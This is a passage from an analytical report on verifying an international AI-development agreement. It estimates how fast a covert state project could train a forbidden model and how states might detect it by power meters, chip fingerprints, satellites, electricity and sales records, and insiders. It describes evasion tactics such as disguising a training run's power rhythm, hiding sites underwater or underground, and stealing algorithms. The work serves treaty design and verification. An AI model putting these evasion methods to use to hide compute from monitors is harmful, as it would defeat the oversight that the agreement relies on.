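Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

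The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive, but the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and the 2023 figure extrapolates from them to runs more than 10,000 times larger. The total also falls short of the historical estimate by a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues think could reflect better data or methods they didn't cover. Epoch AI thinks scale is an important part of the explanation, but that better data more easily explains a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute.

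Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the contribution of data directly by training small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with different combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer methods improved it 3.7-fold. When they changed both together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. They suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

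A public contest gives a similar rate. Competitors try to train a model of 124 million weights to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the FLOP required at this scale fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with the training text held constant. Competitors saved nearly all their time by doing fewer operations. Other speed-ups, such as higher utilisation, contributed only about 1.1-fold between 2024 and 2026. This supports using the fall in FLOP to estimate the fall in training time, at least for small models.

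How much a violator gains from better algorithms depends on the total FLOP of its run. A covert run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 75 times larger than the 2023 runs in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, so it would already get most of the benefit that transformers have brought. But a violator with a fixed stock of chips can't keep making its runs bigger, as frontier developers do, so it would gain only from new methods that work at its own scale. If those methods cut the compute needed 1.6-fold a year, the 289-day run would still take 211 days after eight months and 154 after sixteen, instead of 145 and 72.

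States can't rely on the slower rate, because it comes from models far smaller than any forbidden one. Progress may also be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, and think future progress may depend on similarly rare design changes. Such a change could cut training time suddenly after years of small improvements.

### How an agreement could change the rate

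*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. An agreement can slow further progress but can't make people forget methods they already know.

A compute cap would probably slow progress somewhat even without any limit on research. Some methods show their advantage only in large trials, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to make them harder to discover as well as harder to exploit. Research also uses a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments.

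But small experiments would continue. The largest runs by Patel and Han took 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could complete a run of that size in 26 minutes at 40% utilisation. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would probably need some restrictions on research as well if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### Published and stolen methods

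A violator doesn't have to make its own discoveries. Contestants in the training competition publish full details of every record, and other groups release complete training methods and text collections. All of this would remain available after an agreement began. A covert project could also use any research published later, which could shorten its training run.

The leading companies keep some of their methods secret, but these secrets are hard to protect. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with model weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. Methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report lists 44 ways they can leak. The experts who took part rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers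 at every level of capability. Even someone who steals only a model's weights may learn some of the methods behind it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as programmes to detect disloyal staff. The highest two could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. From the second level up, the main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. Companies might need government help to reach the top levels, and the restrictions would slow their work.

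A state could shorten a covert run suddenly by stealing better algorithms. If compute requirements halve every eight months and a company's secret methods are a year ahead of the published ones, a state that stole them could cut a 289-day run to 102 days. Other states that didn't know about the theft would still be planning for 289 days. They should therefore base their estimates of T on the best methods that any developer may have, including unpublished ones.

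### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, but the accounts of the two companies that have reported on this in most detail differ. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic's staff sorted the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took, but published only the overall shares.

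Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

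The October report and Anthropic's estimate can both be accurate, because the report concerns the speed of progress and the estimate concerns the share of work that AI leads. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks, the remaining tasks or a shortage of compute for experiments may still limit how fast progress goes.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution would make progress accelerate without extra people or chips only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of AI coding agents, though they think it is rising.

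Tadepalli finds that such an acceleration requires two things. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow the rest, and each chip must do more and more research, because otherwise a fixed number of chips supplies a fixed amount of AI labour. The first condition looks likely to hold. The second is close to the threshold, since efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Progress accelerates in 49% of the paper's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which would be scarce in a covert project.

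If AI research did accelerate, an agreement that limits only training might not stop it. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress simply by running, and that rules aimed at human researchers would then be much less effective. A violator could also use its hidden chips for research before training. If automated researchers used all 10,000 H100s for 100 days and found a way to halve the compute required, the violator would have its model after about 245 days instead of 289, and only 145 of those days would be spent on training.

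## The whole covert project, from diverting chips to a usable model

Covert project time runs from the first diversion of chips to a usable model. Before a forbidden training run can start, a state has to obtain chips, equip a site and find a training method that works. After the run, it has to turn the result into something it can use. Other states can discover the project at any stage, so even if the run ends too quickly for them to stop it, they may have had months to notice the preparations.

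### From chips to a working model

A state that already owns AI chips can leave some out of its declaration when the agreement begins, but one without chips must smuggle them. Past smuggling into China, in breach of American export controls, gives some idea of how fast this can go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. The controls date from October 2022, so the median works out at about 17,000 a month, a pace at which smugglers could gather 10,000 in under three weeks. But those chips went to many buyers, and smuggling would be slower if inspectors tracked each chip from the factory.

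Individual shipments can be very small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $31,000 per H100, that is about 430 chips, or about nine per shipment. At that rate, a state would need more than 1,000 shipments to collect 10,000 chips. Governments can also help. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips.

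The chips then need a building with enough power, cooling and network equipment. xAI says it took 122 days to equip a former factory in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in 2024. A secret site would probably be much smaller, but its builders couldn't openly hire contractors or ask suppliers for help. A new cluster may also be unreliable for months, as the one described in *SIGMA* was.

Developers next run experiments, because they can't calculate in advance which training text, model design and settings will work best. They try many combinations on small models before committing to a large run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final runs. If the final run takes time T and uses a share s of the project's chip time, the experiments and the run together take T/s. For the 29-day run on 1,000 H100s, the total is 290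 days at OpenAI's ratio and 58 days if half the compute goes to experiments.

OpenAI's ratio probably overstates what a violator needs, because the company was looking for methods that nobody had found before. A violator can copy published ones. It can also do many of its experiments before it hides anything, or on clusters too small for the agreement to monitor. But small trials don't always predict how a large run will behave, so some large runs may fail. If each attempt fails with probability q, on average halfway through, the expected loss is

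q / (1 − q) × T / 2.

When one attempt in three fails, a 29-day run loses about seven days on average. The loss is smaller if the operators can restart from a copy saved before the problem began.

Post-training may add very little chip time, or it may take more than twice as much as pre-training, as it did with Beam. Running the finished model requires no new chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs the memory of at least 25 H100s, so the 1,000 chips that trained it could run up to 40 copies.

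The table adds up the stages for a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, starting when the state has its chips. Both columns assume 90 days to prepare the site. The first column assumes that experiments and failed runs use half as much compute as the run itself. The second uses OpenAI's ratio and assumes a post-training stage as long as Beam's.

| Stage | Copying published methods | Experimenting as much as OpenAI |
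|---|---|---|
| Preparing the site | 90 days | 90 days |
| Experiments and failed runs | 15 days | 261 days |
| Pre-training | 29 days | 29 days |
| Post-training | 1 day | 63 days |
| Total | 135 days | 443 days |

States that need 60 days to respond can't stop a 29-day run that they discover after it has started. In the first column, they have 75 days to discover the whole project, and in the second they have 383, provided that something reveals it early enough. In practice the stages would overlap. Engineers could start experiments on the first few hundred chips while others were still arriving, and a state could prepare the site before the agreement began.

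### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed public estimates for a whole covert project come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development from about 2030. In one branch, China secretly breaks the deal.

The group first estimates how many chips China could hide. Its Covert Project Supplement, quoted in the comments on *Additional Research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes the United States competently carries out the group's proposed policies. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance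 of detection. The branch assumes about 500,000, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that the scenario expects to exist at the start of 2029.

Popular accounts round these figures differently. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Both accounts rely on the group's own work, so neither independently confirms it.

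The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further work gives a best guess that a project with a tenth of the compute would make research progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The table shows how many years a project would need to make one year of a leading laboratory's progress if every further tenfold cut in compute has the same effect.

| Compute compared with the laboratory | Low estimate | Best guess | High estimate |
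|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 30 times less | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 100 times less | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |

The group expects a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, so it would need about 14 years to do one year of their work. This extrapolation is rough, but it agrees with the scenario, in which superintelligence would arrive about a year after the date of the pause if there were no deal. One reader took the branch to mean that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why one year's work should take more than ten. A co-author of the scenario replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have far less of it.

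The group's modelling gives about a 10% chance that such a project would reach "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts, without being discovered before 2040. The group thinks the deal itself has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

### Why the answer is a decade and not a few weeks

The duration formula gives a very different answer for the same stock. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP per day. They would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap in any of the four drafts, would take them 58 days.

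The formula gives the time to perform a known number of operations with existing methods, while the AI Futures Project estimates the time to reach an ability that no AI has when the deal begins. Nobody knows how many operations that would take, and the covert project would have to discover new methods through many experiments and probably several generations of models. Each generation might need only a few weeks of training, and the project would spend most of the decade working out what to train next.

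The relevant figure depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If drafters set a low cap because they think a model just above it could already be dangerous, other states have days or weeks to stop a training run on a chip stock this large, plus any warning they get from the earlier stages. If the danger comes from AI well beyond anything that exists, other states may have years, and a single undetected run would be a serious violation but not yet a catastrophe. Both timescales can apply to the same project, since one that needs ten years to reach its final aim would break every proposed cap early on.

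### Objections to the long estimate

Several readers of *AI 2040* worry about a sudden advance in AI design. One points out that, by a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. If somebody found a method as efficient as the brain, the median hidden stock could run the equivalent of more than a million brains. The group replies that there have been few large, sudden improvements that work with much less compute than the leading developers use. People have long tried and failed to build brain-like designs, though progress in neuroscience might make it easier.

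Past experience only partly supports this reply. The switch to transformers helped large runs much more than small ones, and a similar advance would help a project with a few hundred chips less than a larger one. But at 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month, so a covert project of that size could use most methods that need scale, though it would mainly lack the compute to search for them.

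The covert project might also get better algorithms from outside. Under the group's plan, companies would publish their AI research, and covert projects in the scenario would see nearly all of it. The group replies that legal progress would come mostly from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy, while regulators held back progress in algorithms. A lot then depends on how well regulators do this. Legal research might still halve the compute needed every two years, a third as fast as the historical trend that Ho and colleagues found. If every improvement reached the project, each of its chips would do as much after ten years as 32 did at the start, which would cancel its 30-fold disadvantage against the laboratories of 2030. One reader doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, because governments find it much easier to control physical objects such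 as chips and factories.

Another reader objects that the project may take longer than estimated, because most chips fail after about five years and the project couldn't replace them. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 200,000 of the 500,000 chips would still work after ten years, while at 30% a year only about 14,000 would. Chip failures could therefore cripple a ten-year project, even though they hardly affect a training run of a few weeks.

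The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that substantial uncertainty remains. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The table above shows that the interval around it is wide enough to change 14 years to 6 or 22.

The estimate also depends on when the deal starts. *AI 2040* assumes it starts about one year before the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In a reply to a comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, one of the authors says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts when the automated coder arrives or later. A project that began with such an AI could use it for research from the first day.

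This matters more now because the group has shortened its forecasts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, when they recorded the interview in July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. On 10 November, the group published another update, in which it expects the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI, to happen in 2027. If that is right, a deal starting in 2029 or 2030 would come well after the automated coder arrives, and the decade would no longer be a safe planning figure, even if every other assumption held.

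### Starting from an existing model

A violator can also save time by starting from a model somebody else has trained. Open-weight models are the easiest to obtain because anyone can download their weights. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. Even under an agreement, nobody could recall copies already downloaded, so a covert project would start only that far behind without having trained anything.

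How much time this saves depends on how much training the project still has to do. If training time scales with 16-bit peak speed, Beam's pre-training would take about 31 days on 10,000 H100s and its reinforcement learning about 67. A state that downloaded a pre-trained model but repeated all the reinforcement learning would save less than a third of the total. It would save more by downloading a model that had completed both stages and adding only the abilities it wanted. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit on post-training that would apply to such a run, but even a small cluster could reach that limit within days.

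A state could get further ahead by stealing a closed model, especially one that its developer hasn't released. In the group's scenario, a covert project takes 14 years to make the progress a leading laboratory makes in one. At that rate, if the best closed model is three months ahead of the best open one, stealing it could save the project up to three and a half years. The real saving is probably smaller, because catching up with an existing model usually takes much less effort than making the same progress for the first time.

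In *AI 2040*, the participating countries stop training larger models until they are confident they can prevent model theft, a point they reach by January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the date isn't essential because the pause could last longer. But the plan depends on the countries eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. If they resume training too early and somebody steals a new model, the covert project gains everything the legal laboratories achieved with their much larger stock of chips.

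Distillation from a legal model could give a project some of the same benefit without theft. The group expects that monitoring use of the legal models would make it very hard for a covert project to rely on the best of them for research unnoticed. It has also proposed ways to limit distillation, but it still lists better bounds on what a project could gain from distillation as an open problem.

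## How quickly hidden training can be found

A covert project may leave signs for months before its main training run begins. Detection time, D, is the time until someone notices a sign plus the time investigators then need to check it before governments are willing to act. At a declared site with monitoring equipment, both parts together could take hours or days. Nobody has measured either part for hidden AI sites, where noticing a sign could take longer than the training run.

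### Power meters at declared sites

When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange their results, over and over. They draw more power while calculating, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't share such a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether inspectors could use this rhythm to detect secret training with a meter on a site's power supply. The inspectors would own the meter, so they wouldn't have to trust the operator or its chips.

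The researchers simulated a data centre whose operator claims to be running only finished models. In some simulations this was largely true, and in others a large training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers used a sonar method that can follow a tone as its pitch changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

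The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the run, assuming that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. Only one, in its most extreme forms, hid the training in more than half of the five-minute periods. But inspectors can combine weak evidence from many periods. The table shows the share of 200 simulated runs they would catch under each of the two most effective forms of disguise. The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm for about one honest site in a thousand.

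| Time watched | Second-best disguise | Best disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | no figure |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

This test would have missed nearly all the runs that went undetected for a full day, no matter how long the inspectors watched, so catching them would require a different kind of monitor.

In a trial on a real chip, training an equally good model took 93% more compute with the best disguise and 267% more with the second-best. With the best disguise, a 29-day run would take 56 days. States that can respond in ten days would then have 46 days to discover the run by some other method, instead of 19.

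Kimpson and colleagues measured these costs on a model with only 30 million weights, so the figures may not hold for a large one. The detection rates come entirely from simulated power data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but they built their own model of ordinary use and haven't checked it against a real site. To protect the grid, operators may install equipment that smooths a site's power use, and this could also hide the rhythm. The researchers suggest placing a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

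An alarm wouldn't prove a violation. Other regular workloads can produce a similar rhythm, and the site may have permission for small training runs, which this method can't distinguish from large ones. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. If they were already in the building, they might determine whether there was a violation within days, but that is a judgment, since no such inspection regime has ever operated.

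### Records kept by the chips

A power meter can reveal training while it is happening. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a check that also works after training has ended. At random moments, each AI chip would save a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was holding in memory. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner for records of the training run that produced those weights. They could check that the records were genuine by repeating small parts of the training. An owner might tamper with a chip to stop it from saving fingerprints, but most methods leave physical damage that inspectors could find.

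The speed of detection depends on the interval between inspections. In Shavit's calculation, the run lasts longer than the interval, and inspectors have a high chance of finding it within one interval of its end. Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer would raise the owner's chance of escaping by less than 5%, because each round of inspections would be less likely to include one of those chips but the run would last through more rounds.

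In Shavit's main example, inspections take place every 30 days and each chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

A 30-day interval between inspections would be too long for many of the runs considered here. A 29-day run could start just after one inspection and finish before the next. The fingerprints are also too infrequent for a three-day run, during which each chip would have only about a 26% chance of saving one.

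Shavit suggests that inspectors try to catch runs before they reach the cap by setting a threshold at some fraction of it, looking for runs above that threshold, and examining chips on a rolling basis. A fingerprint is evidence against the chip's owner only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the threshold, so the calculation covers runs that reach at least twice the threshold. If a run would reach the cap in 29 days and other states need ten days to respond, inspectors must find it by day 19.

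| Inspectors' threshold | Run reaches twice the threshold | Time left to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the cap | after 14.5 days | 4.5 days |
| A tenth of the cap | after 5.8 days | 13 days |

The lower threshold gives inspectors more time, but they have to examine more chips and owners have to account for more small runs. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would already require owners to accept monitoring of any run above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap.

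These are all design figures, not results from a working system. Shavit notes that researchers still have no proven way to check training records against an owner determined to fake them. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may also lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate them. The system can therefore reliably catch only training runs too large for these chips. Chips that their owners have hidden must be found by other means.

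### Satellite images

Satellites can photograph a suspected site without its government's permission. The images show buildings, roads and outdoor equipment, but not the chips or what the chips are doing. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres, the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could distinguish an AI data centre from other data centres.

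The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown sites or monitoring activity in finished ones. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so analysts may see construction long before any training starts.

Analysts may not recognise a data centre while it is being built, though. On 15 October 2024, the company Khazna announced that it had started building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the previous day shows the outline of the site. Thirteen months later, the roof was well under way. Builders usually install cooling equipment and substations after the roof and walls, so without the announcement, an analyst might have waited more than a year for clear signs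 that the site was a data centre.

If a state converts an existing building, other states have less construction to see and less time to see it. xAI, for example, equipped its Memphis factory in 122 days. If a state finishes its hidden site before the agreement begins, other states may have only old images of the work.

Checking a known site is much easier. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, and an aerial photograph taken in March 2025 helped reveal that it had installed 35. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds that 80% of its power estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. States that know a site only from images will be at least that uncertain about its training time.

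Heat sensors could help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart expect a working data centre to stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think states could begin using infrared satellites for this within a year. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can detect features about 3.5 metres across, but leaves its use on data centres to future research.

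By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had located sites with an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30–79%). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a much lower figure, 15%, but it is older and is a share of chips rather than computing capacity. Neither figure measures the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI often learns of a data centre from news reports and company announcements and then looks for building permits, and a secret project would try to avoid all three. Epoch AI also hasn't tried to find every site, and it warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing.

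### The 10-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that other states could find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) if the sites were not deliberately concealed. They expect detection to become much harder below that size. The table shows their main reasons.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical outdoor equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
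|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small air-conditioning units | 43% | 10,000–30,000 |

Building size helps explain why detection would become harder below 10 MW. The rarity of the equipment can't explain it alone, because the first two rows both show 3%. A 10 MW site can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has a row of tall cooling towers beside it, though air-cooled chillers would look normal. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

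The only direct test Koopmanschap and Barten cite is a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to identify data centres. It recognised every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold is based on this single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

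The classifier's perfect score above 10 MW also doesn't show that states could search a whole country this way. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of ordinary buildings to check. Some large sites may lack the usual features. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

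Satellite detection depends on a site's power and equipment, not its computing speed, so a site just below the detection threshold can do more training as chips improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten think other states can't rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the state that runs it actively hides it, though they consider one at the upper end difficult to conceal. They stress that this judgment is very uncertain. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, well before a 60-day response took effect.

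### Underground and underwater sites

A state could hide its chips from satellites by putting them underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that such a site could in principle support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Other states would have their best chance of finding the site during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and public tracking systems follow the ships that lay power cables. The site would be much harder to detect once it was in place, though maintenance might still reveal it.

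According to the paper, an underground site is easier to maintain and its construction is easier to hide, but other states would probably have a better chance of finding it once it is finished. Scher and Thiergart note that states already have various ways to detect underground construction. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could also help, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that operators must place them near the suspected site. These instruments are therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

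### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than during the day, while a data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock. An electricity company could probably recognise this pattern from a few days of records, but it would still have to find out what was using the power.

A 10 MW load could be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital, among other things. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Millions of ordinary customers in the United States alone each have a load similar to that of a 0.1 MW data centre. Comparing electricity records with satellite images would shorten the list of candidates, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power.

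This method also depends on the electricity company's cooperation. A government looking for private violators on its own territory can demand the records, but a government that is itself cheating can withhold or falsify them. A site with its own generators may not appear in the records.

Internet traffic offers even less evidence of hidden training. The chips in a cluster exchange huge amounts of data during training, but nearly all of it stays on the site's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten think the traffic that leaves the site might give a weak signal, which a careful operator could remove.

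### Chip sales records

Sales records can reveal a hidden stock of chips before anyone starts training on it. Epoch AI assumes that companies install chips about three months after buying them when it estimates which chips a data centre contains. If a covert project took as long, an unexplained purchase could give other states about three months' warning. But the three-month figure is an assumption about ordinary companies, and a state could store chips for much longer.

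The records show who owns chips more often than where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but investigators would still have to find those chips and check that none were missing.

New chips are easier to track. Shavit proposes a directory that records every transfer, so the last recorded holder has to explain any missing chips. D then depends on how soon someone checks that holder's stock. With yearly checks, nearly a year could pass before anyone noticed that chips were missing.

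Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones mainly when the agreement begins. The search could then take months and still succeed, as long as it ended before a violator had prepared a site and trained a model. But any chips they missed would remain a threat, and old sales records would become harder to check as companies closed and staff moved on.

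### People with inside knowledge

Employees can reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as plans for a training run that hasn't started. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work could each verify an agreement on their own if fully developed. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could clearly evade them. But they say it is unclear how well the human methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

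Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A covert project could use published methods and a smaller, carefully chosen team. It might need still fewer people as AI takes over more research and engineering.

The table shows how the number of people who know about the project affects the chance that at least one of them reports it within the detection window, counting from the start of the run. It assumes that each person has a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, independently of the others.

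| People who know | 29-day run, 10-day response | 289-day run, 60-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 27% |
| 287 | 14% | 84% |

The 1% figure is illustrative. A state would probably choose people less likely to talk and watch them closely, so the true chance could be far lower. It could also be higher if other states offered rewards and safe ways to make contact. People who join during the preparations have longer to report the project, which raises the chance of detection, especially for short runs.

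Regular interviews could encourage reports, because they would give everyone a chance to speak privately with an inspector. If interviews were held every three months, someone who didn't dare to contact an inspector on their own might wait up to three months to report. However, the project's government would have to allow the interviews, and it could leave the staff of a hidden site off the interview list.

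Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computer systems without that permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The uneven record of discovering secret weapons programmes suggests that a source might report the project on its first day or never. Governments that receive such a report must then decide whether to believe it.

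### From suspicion to evidence

A challenge inspection could settle many of these doubts, because inspectors inside a building can see whether it contains AI chips. But an inspection can start only after another source has identified the site, so it adds to D. If the treaty gives the suspected state ten days to open the building, and other states then need ten days to respond, they must identify the site by day 9 of a 29-day run. If access takes 30 days, the run will end before inspectors arrive unless states requested the inspection before it began.

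Inspectors may also find something ambiguous, such as an empty hall with unusually large power cables. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps for such cases. States could first ask for an explanation, then begin a focused investigation, demand closer monitoring, require a temporary halt to a group of chips, and finally impose partial penalties. If they took these steps one at a time, with a week for each, they would not demand a halt until the fourth week. For short training runs, they might have to demand the halt first and investigate while the chips were off.

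Halting training is much easier at a declared site, where inspectors know which chips to switch off and can confirm that they stay off. At a suspected hidden site, a state can deny that there is anything to halt. Other states must then decide whether its refusal to admit inspectors is enough evidence to act on.

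## How long states have taken to respond to arms control violations

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after detection. His main point, quoted in Brad Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), was that even near-certain detection won't stop a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

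Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the research organisation RAND, discussed four kinds of reaction: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He also doubted that restoring the balance would deter violations, since a country that cheated and failed would be no worse off than before. He wanted injured countries to show that they would punish a violation even if doing so harmed them too, for example by raising their defence spending and risking a faster arms race.

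His argument is stronger still if the response comes too late. Suppose a successful violation is worth G to the cheat, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is L. If other states respond in time to take away the gain, the cheat can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

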